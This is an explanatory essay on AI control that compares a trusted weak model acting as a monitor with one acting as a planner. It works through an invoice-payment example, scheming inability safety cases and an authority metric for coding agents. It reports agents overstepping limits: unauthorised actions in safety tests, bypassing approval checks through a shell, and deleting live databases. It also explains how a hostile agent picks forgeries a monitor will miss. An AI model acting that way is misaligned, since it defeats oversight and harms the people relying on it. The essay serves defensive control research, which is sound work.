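# Trusting an AI Model as a Planner Versus Trusting It as a Monitor

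## Two jobs for a model considered too weak to scheme

In AI safety, scheming means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend while strategically hiding this from them. Such a system could behave well in every test and badly once it had something to gain, so ordinary testing gives limited assurance against it. AI control is research on getting useful work out of a capable model without assuming that it is free of such goals. Many proposals rely on a second, smaller model, called the trusted model, that developers judge very unlikely to scheme, usually because it is too weak to. An untrusted model is one capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming.

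A trusted model can work as a monitor or as a planner. A monitor judges each action that another model proposes, then approves it, blocks it or raises an alarm. A planner chooses the goals, steps and tools itself, and its choices take effect unless something stops them. In the standard use, the trusted model monitors an untrusted model and passes the most suspicious proposed actions to a person.

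Developers worry about leaving decisions to their strongest models because some of these models keep looking for ways around limits where earlier ones stopped, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This behaviour led OpenAI to pause internal access to one long-running model. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reported that agents built on leading Anthropic and OpenAI models, with safeguards deliberately reduced, took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

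### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a firm has 10,000 supplier invoices to pay. In version A, a strong untrusted agent compares each invoice with the contract and the delivery record, then proposes a payment. A small trusted model reviews every proposal before any money leaves the account.

In version B, the small model decides which invoices the firm pays, how much and when, and it consults a strong model when a contract is too difficult for it. The strong model is then an adviser, meaning a stronger model that the planner uses as a tool and whose answers the planner cannot fully check. In both versions, ordinary payment software makes the transfer. That software is the executor, the component that carries out a chosen step. In other systems, the executor may itself be a model.

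Two rates describe how well the reviewer in version A performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful proposals it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals it flags. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 proposed payments are harmful. A reviewer with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 90 of those, along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The firm's staff would find slightly more harmless payments than harmful ones among the flags, and ten harmful payments would go out unflagged. Neither rate applies to the small model in version B, which has no proposals to flag.

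### From weakness to trust

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming by three conditions. The system is misaligned, with objectives that differ from those its developers intended. It is covert, hiding its objectives and abilities, cooperating while someone is watching, and acting on its own aims when the risk of detection is low. It is also strategic, carrying out multi-step plans rather than only reacting. Some earlier writers used the word only for behaviour during training, but Balesni and colleagues extend it to deployment, where an agent that handles invoices would do its damage. An agent that pays the wrong supplier because it misread a digit is not scheming, and neither is one that openly announces it will ignore a payment limit.

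They also split the risk into factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

They doubt that anyone can yet put reliable numbers on these factors, but the case for weak models only requires the first to be close to zero, because the product is then close to zero whatever the other two are. A developer can't use this argument to clear a strong model. Showing that the middle factor is low would require evidence about the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues considered the science of that too immature to be the main basis of a safety argument. Monitoring reduces the last factor, since a scheming agent in version A does little harm if the reviewer stops its payments.

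The argument that a weak model cannot scheme starts from the abilities scheming requires. Given a goal and a strong incentive, the model must be able to recognize that someone with opposing aims can influence whether it succeeds. It must then work out a response and carry it out, by playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the overseer's aims. This takes strategic reasoning and situational awareness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides situational awareness into knowledge of facts about language models and their deployment, the ability to relate those facts to objectives, and an active search for information about current oversight. For the invoice reviewer, this would mean knowing that it is a language model whose verdicts release money, relating that to one of its goals, and trying to find out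 whether anyone audits the verdicts.

A developer can test for these abilities with a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions cover how a misaligned AI should go about a deception, and others cover the model's own training and use, such as how much of its code a person reads before running it. The developer trains the model on part of the quiz and scores it on the rest. This training makes it hard for the model to sandbag, or underperform on purpose to hide an ability. If the model still cannot answer without writing out its reasoning, the developer presumes that it could not plan a deception silently either.

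A model becomes harder to clear as it becomes more capable, so a developer who relies on such tests ends up able to trust only its less capable models. "Trusted" here means only that the developers are confident the model is not treating them as an adversary. A trusted model may still be gullible or bad at arithmetic, and a strong model may have exactly the goals its developers hoped for but count as untrusted because no test shows that it does.

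The inference can fail in several ways. A quiz answered in one pass does not measure how well a model can plan when it has learned to reason at length and can work over many steps. Models also learn from human writing, which often shows people concealing their motives, so a model might reproduce a deception it could not have invented. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person or another AI system could also fine-tune a weak model to carry out a plan it could not have devised itself.

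Google DeepMind applied the inability argument to a real model when it published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case rests on the claims that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model does poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. They also found no proof that the model had not sandbagged. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* sets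 out a safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. That case includes an inability argument, but the paper anticipates that future versions would remove it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a demanding case, though. A trusted model is meant to be well below the strongest systems, and the presumption seems reasonable for a model that fails such tests by a wide margin. The more damaging objection from Barrett and colleagues concerns the other claim, that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital put more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the $1 billion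 that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved concealment, but both involved access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls. A small model that decides payments would have that kind of access.

### Failing and betraying

A model is trustworthy in deployment, as the term is used here, if it does not deliberately fail when failure matters. This is different from being unable to scheme. A model that could scheme may never do so, and it would then be trustworthy, although nobody could show it. Even a model that never schemes can fail often.

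Suppose the reviewer in version A lets a forged invoice through. The forgery may have been too subtle for it, or unlike anything in its training. The strong agent may have attached a persuasive explanation, or used a phrase that happens to mislead the reviewer. The reviewer may even have done its job, ranking the forgery twelfth in suspicion when staff had time to check only ten payments. In all these cases, either the reviewer or the set-up around it was inadequate. The reviewer has betrayed the firm only if it recognised the forgery and kept quiet because it preferred the outcome.

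The weakness tests address only that last case, which can be hard to tell apart from the others by behaviour. A string of harmless-looking words that makes the reviewer approve a payment might be an ordinary trick or a signal between two models cooperating against the firm. The remedies differ, because training a reviewer to resist tricks does nothing about a reviewer that is deliberately cooperating. When developers use a trusted model, they set aside the possibility of such cooperation but still face all the other cases.

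### The weak model as driver

Version B comes from a proposal to reverse the usual arrangement and make the weak model the "driver". The weak model makes most or all of the relevant choices, and the strong model supplies only hints. If the main danger is a hostile strong model, there is a serious safety case for this, because it takes the decisions away from that model. In version A a hostile agent writes every proposal, so it has 10,000 chances to find a payment that the reviewer will misjudge, and it chooses when to try. In version B the strong model never proposes a payment. It answers when the weak model asks, and it can influence payments only through the decisions of the weak model, which is not working with it.

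*An explanation for every token* tests an extreme form of the idea. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Normally a simple rule picks the next token from those probabilities, but in this experiment a second model picks it. The second model sees the first model's five most likely tokens, writes an explanation in plain language, and chooses a token. The first model then computes new probabilities for the token after that. The second model can also stop the text early or suggest a token of its own. Because each hint from the first model is only one token long, a hostile first model would have very little room to mislead the second.

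In one demonstration, the task was to name the capital of France. The first model, text-davinci-003, gave the word "The" a probability of 99.373% and "Paris" 0.443%. The chooser, GPT-4, picked "Paris", reasoning that nobody would begin such an answer with "The". The answer is correct, but the reasoning is poor, because "The capital of France is Paris" is also a good reply.

The method worked badly with the models of the time. It was brittle, and the final text was often worse than either model could produce alone. Writing an explanation for every token also made the process 100 to 1,000 times slower and more expensive. In the author's tests, however, GPT-4 always chose the token its explanation had pointed to, so a reader could see where each decision came from. The author suspected that the method might work better as both models improved.

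This is weak evidence either way. The experiment consisted of a handful of demonstrations, and the weaker model, text-davinci-003, gave hints to the stronger one, GPT-4. The author had wanted the reverse, but the chooser had to be able to follow the instructions, and text-davinci-003 was the most powerful model whose probabilities could be inspected. The model giving hints was also not trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment did not test the claim about hostile hints.

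Arrangements like version B have since become a commercial product. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes one in which a smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, runs a task from beginning to end, calls the tools, and decides when to consult the larger Opus. Opus sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never calls a tool. Anthropic calls the smaller model the "executor", but it is also the planner, since it chooses the steps as well as carrying them out. The arrangement is meant to save money, and Anthropic reports that it scores better than the smaller model alone. Anthropic does not claim that Sonnet or Haiku is too weak to scheme, and it reports no trial with a hostile adviser. The advice is also typically 400 to 700 tokens long rather than one, which gives an adviser far more room to help or mislead. A small model that can consult Opus may also no longer be weak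 in the sense that the tests measured.

In both versions, the firm has tested its small model and found it very unlikely to scheme. To choose between them, the firm would still have to determine which other properties the model needs to review 10,000 payments and which it needs to decide them.

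## What a planner and a monitor can each make happen

A model that decides payments and a model that reviews them need different properties because their outputs have different effects. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) provided a way to describe such differences. They proposed that automation can take over four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different extent. In the invoice firm, acquiring information means reading the invoice, the contract and the delivery record. Analysis means comparing them, selection means deciding what to pay, and carrying out the action means making the transfer.

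A monitor that only raises alarms works at the analysis stage. It assesses a proposed payment, and somebody else decides what to do about it. A planner works at the selection stage, so when it fails, its mistake becomes an action that nobody else chose.

A monitor that can block actions is harder to assign to one of the four stages. Refusing a payment is a decision about an action, though a narrow one, so the reviewer in version A shares some of the selection with the strong agent. The stages show where in the process a model works, but two models at the same stage can have very unequal power.

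### From keeping a log to substituting an action

The weakest monitor only keeps a log. Staff can read why it found a payment odd, but only after the money has gone. A monitor that sends alerts gives someone a chance to act, though how much they can do depends on whether the payment waits for them. A blocking monitor can itself stop the payment. The most powerful kind can replace the proposed action with another, such as a smaller payment or a payment to a different account.

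Blocking monitors also differ in what happens when they give no answer. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online encyclopedia, reproduces a revised, eight-level version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of human-machine interaction. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At level 6, it performs the action unless the human disapproves. If the small reviewer takes the human's place and crashes overnight, no payments go out that night under the level 5 rule, but every proposed payment goes out under the level 6 rule.

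*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a computer-security paper, models a monitor as an abstract machine that examines a program's actions in order and changes the sequence when it violates a policy. The monitor can end the program, or suppress one dangerous action and let the program continue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later found that monitors with simple remedies can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, while monitors that can edit the sequence of actions can enforce more properties.

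"No payment exceeds the contract price" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by stopping the first payment that would break the rule. "Every payment has a matching entry in the ledger" is harder to enforce if the agent pays before it writes the entry, because the books then fail to match for a moment even when nothing has gone wrong. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either stop it at every payment or let the payment through with no guarantee that the entry will follow. If the monitor can also edit the agent's sequence of actions, it can hold the payment until the entry arrives and then release both.

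A monitor that can only block payments cannot guarantee that the firm pays every valid invoice, because it cannot add a payment that the agent never proposed. A monitor that could add or replace payments might be able to, but it would then be choosing payees and amounts, so the firm would have to trust its judgement as it would a planner's. "Monitor" here therefore means a model that can at most block, unless the text says otherwise.

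### Measuring authority by outcomes

A component's authority is the set of outcomes it can bring about, alone or jointly with others. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures authority using a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. Each entry specifies a result and a test for whether it has happened. In the paper's banking example, the listed outcome is that compensation reaches a client's account, not that a component requests or approves the payment.

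For each outcome, Chen and colleagues then ask which groups of participants could bring it about, counting people and language models as participants but not ordinary software that applies fixed rules. They keep only the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring about the outcome but could not if any one member dropped out. A case handler at the bank who can make payments directly is a coalition of one. If a payment reviewer must approve each request, the handler and the reviewer form a coalition of two. If the handler has no access to payments, there is no coalition, because nobody in the system can compensate the client.

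The last step gives each participant a score:

authority of p = (1/N) × the sum, over all outcomes x, of 1/d(p, x)

Here N is the number of outcomes on the list, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that contains participant p. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. A participant gets no credit for standing by while another brings about an outcome alone.

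The scores of different participants need not add up to 1. If two agents can each delete a file without help, both get the full point, because adding the second agent takes no power from the first. Chen and colleagues call this replication of authority. In separation of authority, the new participant becomes necessary, as the payment reviewer does, and the original participant's score falls.

### What three coding agents can do

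Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They studied OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode in a total of 13 configurations, using a list of 599 outcomes that ranged from reading a file to deploying software. For each configuration, they examined the product's code and ran operations in controlled environments. The researchers supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show what becomes possible once a reviewer agrees but don't measure how good any reviewer's judgement is.

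In the Codex setting "Ask for approval", the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 jointly with the user. The remaining two are out of reach. Its score is therefore:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

With full access, the agent can bring about all 599 outcomes alone and scores 1.000. The main change is that it no longer needs the user's approval for 279 of them. The setting adds only two new outcomes, a password change and the activation of a user group.

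The next table gives the main results from Chen and colleagues. The first three columns of numbers show how many outcomes need at least one, two or three participants, and the other three give the participants' scores. A dash means the configuration does not include that participant.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Agent | User | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 318 | 279 | 0 | 0.764 | 0.233 | – |
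| Codex, model approves | 318 | 279 | 0 | 0.764 | – | 0.457 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | – | – |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.000 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.395 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Default with reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.006 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 |

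OpenCode has a "Build" mode for doing the work and a "Plan" mode for planning it. The agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool in Plan mode, but the two modes can still produce the same 537 outcomes, and a single agent can produce each of them. This is because the Plan agent still has a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and those commands can also change files. It can also pass work to subordinate agents, some of which have the editing tool. Gemini CLI's developers removed the shell from its Plan mode, and the number of outcomes it can produce falls from 552 to 76.

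Gemini CLI also lets its user add a second model as a reviewer. In "Yolo" mode, the agent can bring about 545 of 552 outcomes alone and needs the user for the other seven. With the reviewer added, the total stays at 552, but the agent can bring about only 11 alone, because those finish before the reviewer's check. The agent's score drops by almost half, from 0.916 to 0.468. In Default mode, the user already had to confirm 473 outcomes, and these now require the agent, the user and the reviewer together. Every outcome remains possible with the reviewer, but another party must agree, which is also the role of the small model in version A.

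A reviewer adds this protection only if the agent cannot bypass it. Codex normally asks for approval before it runs a command that force-deletes files. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could open a shell first and enter the command there, where Codex did not check it again. This let the agent delete files inside the working folder without approval. It still needed approval to delete files outside the folder, because Codex runs the shell in a sandbox, which limits what any program the agent starts can reach. OpenCode does not sandbox its shell, and a reworded command there bypassed the check on outside files as well. The researchers reported the bypasses privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September 2026.

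The invoice firm could make the same mistake. If the small model reviews every call to the payment tool but the strong agent can also log in to the bank's website, the agent can pay anyone it likes without a review. The smallest coalition that can make a fraudulent payment is then the agent alone, however good the reviewer is.

### A reviewer with tools of its own

Codex lets the user choose whether a person or a model called the Guardian approves requests. In the table, the person scores 0.233 and the Guardian scores 0.457, which is odd because both review the same 279 outcomes.

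The person's score comes entirely from approvals and is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. The Guardian gets the same amount from its approvals and can also bring about 134 outcomes alone, so its score is (134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457. It can bring these about alone because Codex lets it run its own commands. Its permissions are nominally read-only, and 104 of the 134 outcomes are reads.

The other 30 are more surprising. "Read-only" restricts what the Guardian can do to files, but a command can change many other things on a running computer. Chen and colleagues found 27 such changes, of which 18 alter the settings or state of an open shell and six alter the terminal. One of the other three cancels uncommitted changes to a database through a connection that was already open. The Guardian can also read a record of who has logged in and carry out two operations that require it to start with administrator rights.

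Most of this is harmless, as with an alias in a shell. But the database case would matter to the invoice firm, because a reviewer with an open connection to the ledger might be able to discard payments that the firm had entered but not yet committed. It would do so without approving or refusing anything, so a record of its verdicts would show nothing unusual. The firm may have good reasons to let its reviewer look things up, since a reviewer that sees only the agent's own account of an invoice has little evidence to judge it by. But the firm should check what each lookup tool can change and count that as part of the reviewer's authority.

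### Starting and refusing

The score gives both members of a two-member coalition equal credit. For example, when the Codex agent wants to delete a file outside its working folder, the agent and the user each score 1/2. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, only the agent can start an action and its reviewer can only refuse it, but their scores of 0.468 and 0.450 suggest nearly equal power.

The agent can prevent the outcome by never proposing the action, and the reviewer can prevent it by refusing. But the agent also chooses which actions come up for review, so a hostile agent in version A can search for payments that the reviewer will misjudge. The reviewer cannot respond by proposing a better payment.

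Chen and colleagues chose this equal division deliberately. Their score records whether a participant's contribution is necessary, even when coalition members perform different operations or put in different amounts of effort. This works well for showing where one participant can act unchecked. A firm choosing which of two jobs to give a small model would need at least two separate counts, one of the outcomes the model can start and one of those it can prevent. Under "Ask for approval", the Codex user can prevent 279 outcomes by refusing approval but cannot start any through the approval process. In OpenCode, the agent can reach all 537 outcomes without approval, so refusing approval prevents none of them.

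A reviewer that can only refuse proposals can still steer the outcome if the agent responds to each refusal with another proposal. For example, the reviewer can reject a full payment today and then a full payment next week, until the agent offers half now and half later. The more alternatives the agent is willing to offer, the more the reviewer's refusals determine the result, but the reviewer can never bring about a payment that the agent does not offer.

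A model can cause different outcomes by starting actions than by refusing them, but refusals can also do harm. If a reviewer rejects every payment, the firm will be safe from fraud, but its suppliers will eventually stop delivering. In a power station or a hospital, a monitor that blocked an emergency action could do more harm than most planners.

The averages also give all 599 outcomes equal weight, so committing an order counts as much as reading the first two lines of a file. Only two of the outcomes, committing an order and cancelling one, are business commitments. Suppose only one of the 599 outcomes could do serious harm. An agent that needs approval only for that outcome scores (598 + 1/2)/599, or 0.999. An agent that can bring about the harmful outcome alone but needs approval for the other 598 scores (1 + 598/2)/599, or 0.501. The second agent is more dangerous despite its lower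 score. Chen and colleagues allow for different weights, and a firm using the method would want to set its own.

The scores also measure what participants could do, regardless of how likely they are to do it. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it lowers the agent's score just as much as a careful one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence from Anthropic that people accept most of the permission requests they see. A required approval therefore gives the reviewer a chance to stop something, and the detection rate measures how often the reviewer uses that chance well.

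### The invoice firm's two versions compared

In version A, the smallest coalition that can make the firm pay a forged invoice is the strong agent and the small reviewer, as long as the agent has no other route to the money. Each scores 1/2, and only the agent can start the payment. In version B, the small planner can make the payment alone and scores 1. The strong adviser scores 0 because it has no access to payments and the planner does not need its permission. The payment software gets no score in either version because it only carries out instructions.

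If the firm reduced the reviewer in version A to keeping a log, the agent's score would rise to 1 and the reviewer's would fall to 0. If the firm instead let the reviewer substitute payments, the reviewer could turn any proposal into a payment of its own choice. The formula would still give the reviewer only 1/2, because it would need a proposal to replace, but with 10,000 proposals coming in, that requirement would hardly restrict it.

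Moving from version A to version B therefore removes all of the strong model's authority, which in version A was half the total and included the sole power to initiate actions. That removal is the safety case for the weak planner. The small model, which could only refuse actions in version A, gains full control.

The exchange works only if the adviser has no tools. OpenCode's subordinate agents show how a system can fail to meet this condition. Each has its own shell and scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, and the main agent is not a necessary member of their coalitions. If the small planner handed its difficult invoices to a strong agent that could make payments, the strong agent would regain sole authority over those invoices, although the small model would still be the planner in name. Anthropic's adviser arrangement avoids this because its larger model never calls a tool.

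An adviser that has no tools and a score of 0 may still have a great deal of influence, because the method counts only operations and binding decisions, not advice. If a planner always pays what the adviser recommends, the adviser controls the money, but no one's score changes.

The two jobs also differ in how many things the small model can do wrong. In version A, it answers yes or no 10,000 times. Its answers can combine in 2 to the power of 10,000 ways, but every combination is a selection from the payments that the agent proposed. If all the proposals are correct, the worst its answers can do is withhold money that the firm owes. It can send money to a thief only by mistakenly approving a bad proposal.

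The planner in version B chooses the payee, the amount and the date. Suppose the firm has 500 suppliers, pays in whole dollars up to $10,000, and can pay on any of the next 30 days. The planner can then choose from 500 × 10,000 × 30, or 150 million, possible instructions for each invoice. It can pick a bad one even if no other model makes a mistake.

A planner also acts in sequences. At each step it may look up a contract, consult the adviser, split a payment, or update a supplier's bank details. With 20 options at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences. Some of them do harm even though every step looks ordinary. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying a genuine invoice from that supplier are both routine, but if the new details belong to a fraudster, the fraudster gets the money. This mistake would break no rule about amounts, and checking each step separately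 might not catch it.

These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Most of the 10 trillion sequences would fail or have the same result as another, and the firm could rule out many others, for instance by letting the planner pay only suppliers already on file. A monitor with few possible outputs can also cause a large loss. One mistaken approval of a $5 million payment would cost more than anything a planner could do with a total budget of $100.

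## How an error in each role becomes a loss

The planner in version B can send a bad payment on its own, so its error is enough to cause harm. The reviewer in version A causes harm only when the strong agent proposes a harmful payment and the reviewer misses it.

### Expected loss per payment

Two formulas express this difference. Each gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per payment over many payments:

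planner: pH

monitor: q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fC

Here p is the share of the planner's choices that are harmful, and q is the share of the strong agent's proposals that are harmful. The reviewer has detection rate d and false alarm rate f. H is the harm one bad payment does, and C is the cost of wrongly holding a good one.

The term q(1 − d)H is small if either the agent or the reviewer is good, because a loss requires both to fail. The planner's formula has no factor for a second check. But a monitor also adds a cost, (1 − q)fC, which the firm pays even if nobody proposes a bad payment.

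The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a bad payment costs the firm $20,000, and wrongly holding a good one costs $50 in staff time and delay. The strong agent is honest but fallible, and 10 of every 10,000 payments it proposes are harmful. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It stops eight of the ten bad payments, and the two that pass cost $40,000. It also holds about 100 of the 9,990 good payments, which costs another $5,000. Over 10,000 invoices, the total is about $45,000, or $4.50 per invoice.

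Now the firm gives the same small model the planner's job, and 0.5% of its choices are harmful. That makes 50 bad payments in 10,000 and a loss of $1,000,000. To match version A's loss of $45,000, the planner's rate of bad payments would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 4,400.

Most of the $955,000 gap arises because the strong agent makes fewer mistakes than the small planner. Without a reviewer, the strong agent's ten bad payments would cost $200,000, so its better planning accounts for $800,000 of the gap. The reviewer accounts for the other $155,000. If the small model planned as well as the strong one, version B would also lose $200,000, still more than four times the loss in version A.

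The result also depends on how much it costs to hold a payment. If each false alarm cost about $9,600 instead of $50, the two versions would lose the same amount. That is a lot for a late invoice, but it might be realistic if the supplier delivers oxygen to a hospital and stops delivering when it isn't paid.

The reviewer catches most of the bad payments, but only eight of the roughly 108 payments it flags are harmful, so about 7% of its alarms are right. Harmless payments are so much more common than harmful ones that even the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the bad payments it catches. The formula assumes that staff recognise all eight bad payments when they check them, but they might not after a dozen false alarms in a row. If they released four of the eight, six bad payments would go out in total and the loss would rise to about $125,000.

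### When the agent is hostile

Suppose instead that the strong agent is scheming. It makes 100 bad proposals in the same batch of 10,000, choosing each one to look normal, and the reviewer catches only 10% of them. The 90 that pass cost $1.8 million, and the false alarms add another $5,000. The weak planner is now cheaper because it loses only $1 million.

| Arrangement | Bad payments sent | Good payments held | Loss |
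|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strong agent, no reviewer | 10 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Honest strong agent with reviewer | 2 | about 100 | about $45,000 |
| Small planner | 50 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Hostile strong agent with reviewer | 90 | 99 | about $1,805,000 |

The reversal happens only if the hostile agent makes many bad proposals and the reviewer's detection rate is low. If the reviewer caught 80% of the agent's 100 proposals, version A would lose about $405,000, well below the planner's loss. The two versions lose about the same amount when the reviewer catches about half of the 100. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the agent has to make 56 bad proposals to do more damage than the planner.

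The firm doesn't know whether its agent is hostile, but it can assign a probability to that, take the weighted average of the two outcomes for version A, and compare the result with $1,000,000. With these figures, version B has the lower expected loss only if the firm thinks the agent is more than 54% likely to be hostile, and few firms that believed this would deploy the agent.

But a hostile agent would also choose which payments to corrupt, and it would probably choose ones worth more than $20,000. If each were worth $200,000, the 90 that passed would cost $18 million, and the break-even probability would fall to about 5%. The case for the weak planner is therefore strongest where a few actions can do far more damage than the average one.

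This comparison also favors the planner, because it assumes the planner's error rate would stay at 0.5% in version B even though the hostile model would still be its adviser. If the hostile model's advice led the planner to make just 41 more bad payments, version B would again lose more than version A.

### Errors by chance and errors by selection

In the example, the same reviewer catches 80% of the honest agent's bad proposals but only 10% of the hostile agent's. The rate falls because the honest agent makes bad proposals by chance, while the hostile agent picks ones the reviewer is likely to miss.

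An honest agent makes errors, such as misreading a digit, regardless of whether the reviewer would notice them. These errors are spread across everything that can go wrong with an invoice, and the reviewer catches the share it is able to detect. A hostile agent looks for forgeries the reviewer would miss. Suppose the reviewer has an 80% chance of flagging any given forgery, independently of the others. If a hostile agent drafted 20 different forgeries, there would be a 98.8% chance that at least one would pass (1 − 0.8^20). If the agent could tell which one, perhaps because it had practised on a similar model, it would submit only that one. The reviewer would still detect 80% of forgeries in general, but almost none of those it actually saw.

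A hostile agent can also exploit the same weakness repeatedly. If the reviewer always misses problems in invoices that use one rare format, and only one invoice in a thousand uses it, few accidental errors will occur in that format, but an agent that has discovered the weakness can use the format for every fraudulent invoice.

Testing estimates chance errors fairly well, because a tester can count the failures in a random sample of the work, though the sample may have to be large. If a model makes no mistakes in n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the small planner makes fewer than one bad payment in 4,400, the firm would need it to process about 13,300 test invoices without a bad payment. This is tedious but possible, and the estimate holds as long as the test invoices resemble the real ones.

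A random sample can't give a similar estimate for selected errors, because the error rate depends on how good the attacker is at finding weak spots. The firm can have people or another model play the attacker and measure how often the reviewer misses their best attempts. This is much better than testing on ordinary mistakes, but it only measures detection against those attackers, and a more capable agent may find forgeries they didn't think of.

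The distinction applies to planners too. A supplier who studies how the small planner reads invoices can write one that it will misread every time. The planner's 0.5% then applies only to invoices that nobody designed to fool it.

### Errors over many steps

The formulas treat each payment as one decision, but a planner usually makes many decisions to reach a result. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the planner gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task without a mistake is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60.5%, so about two tasks in five will contain at least one mistake. To complete 99% of such tasks without a mistake, the planner could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

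This calculation overstates the risk if the planner can notice and correct mistakes, or if most mistakes don't affect the outcome. It can also understate the damage. A planner that wrongly concludes at step 3 that two suppliers are the same company may carry out the next 47 steps perfectly on that assumption and still get every payment wrong.

Extra steps can help a monitor. If a fraud takes five visible steps and the reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising each one, it will catch the fraud 83% of the time, as long as its misses are independent. They often won't be, because a reviewer that has accepted a false explanation at step 1 may interpret later steps in light of it. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A reviewer with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks, which would soon tempt the firm to make it less strict.

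### A database deleted by ordinary error

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform when he let a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, manage his servers. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers according to a written description and records the equipment it manages in a "state file". The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

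Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to create new ones. When he saw the long list of what it was creating, he stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then wrote that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one.

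The command deleted the servers, the automatic backups and the live database, which held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

The agent announced the command before running it and admitted the deletion when he asked, so its behavior looks nothing like scheming. Every step was reasonable by itself, including the last one, since it makes sense to remove servers with the tool that created them. The harm came from running that command with the wrong state file.

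Grigorev was the monitor at this point, and he missed the error. He had stopped one bad command earlier that evening because the list of new servers looked wrong. He let the one that caused the loss run because the agent's explanation sounded logical and he hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the old folder. A reviewer who judges a step by its explanation can approve it for the same reason the planner chose it. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He no longer lets it run commands, and he reviews each Terraform plan and carries out destructive actions himself.

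A single accident does not establish an error rate, but it does show that an agent with a planner's authority can do serious damage through an ordinary mistake, even when it runs on a capable model, as Claude Code does. Such accidents still happen with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

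### Harm that nobody can undo

Whether a mistake becomes a large loss depends partly on how long a firm has to reverse it. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder said that the deletion took only one call to the cloud provider, Railway, and that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, 2026).

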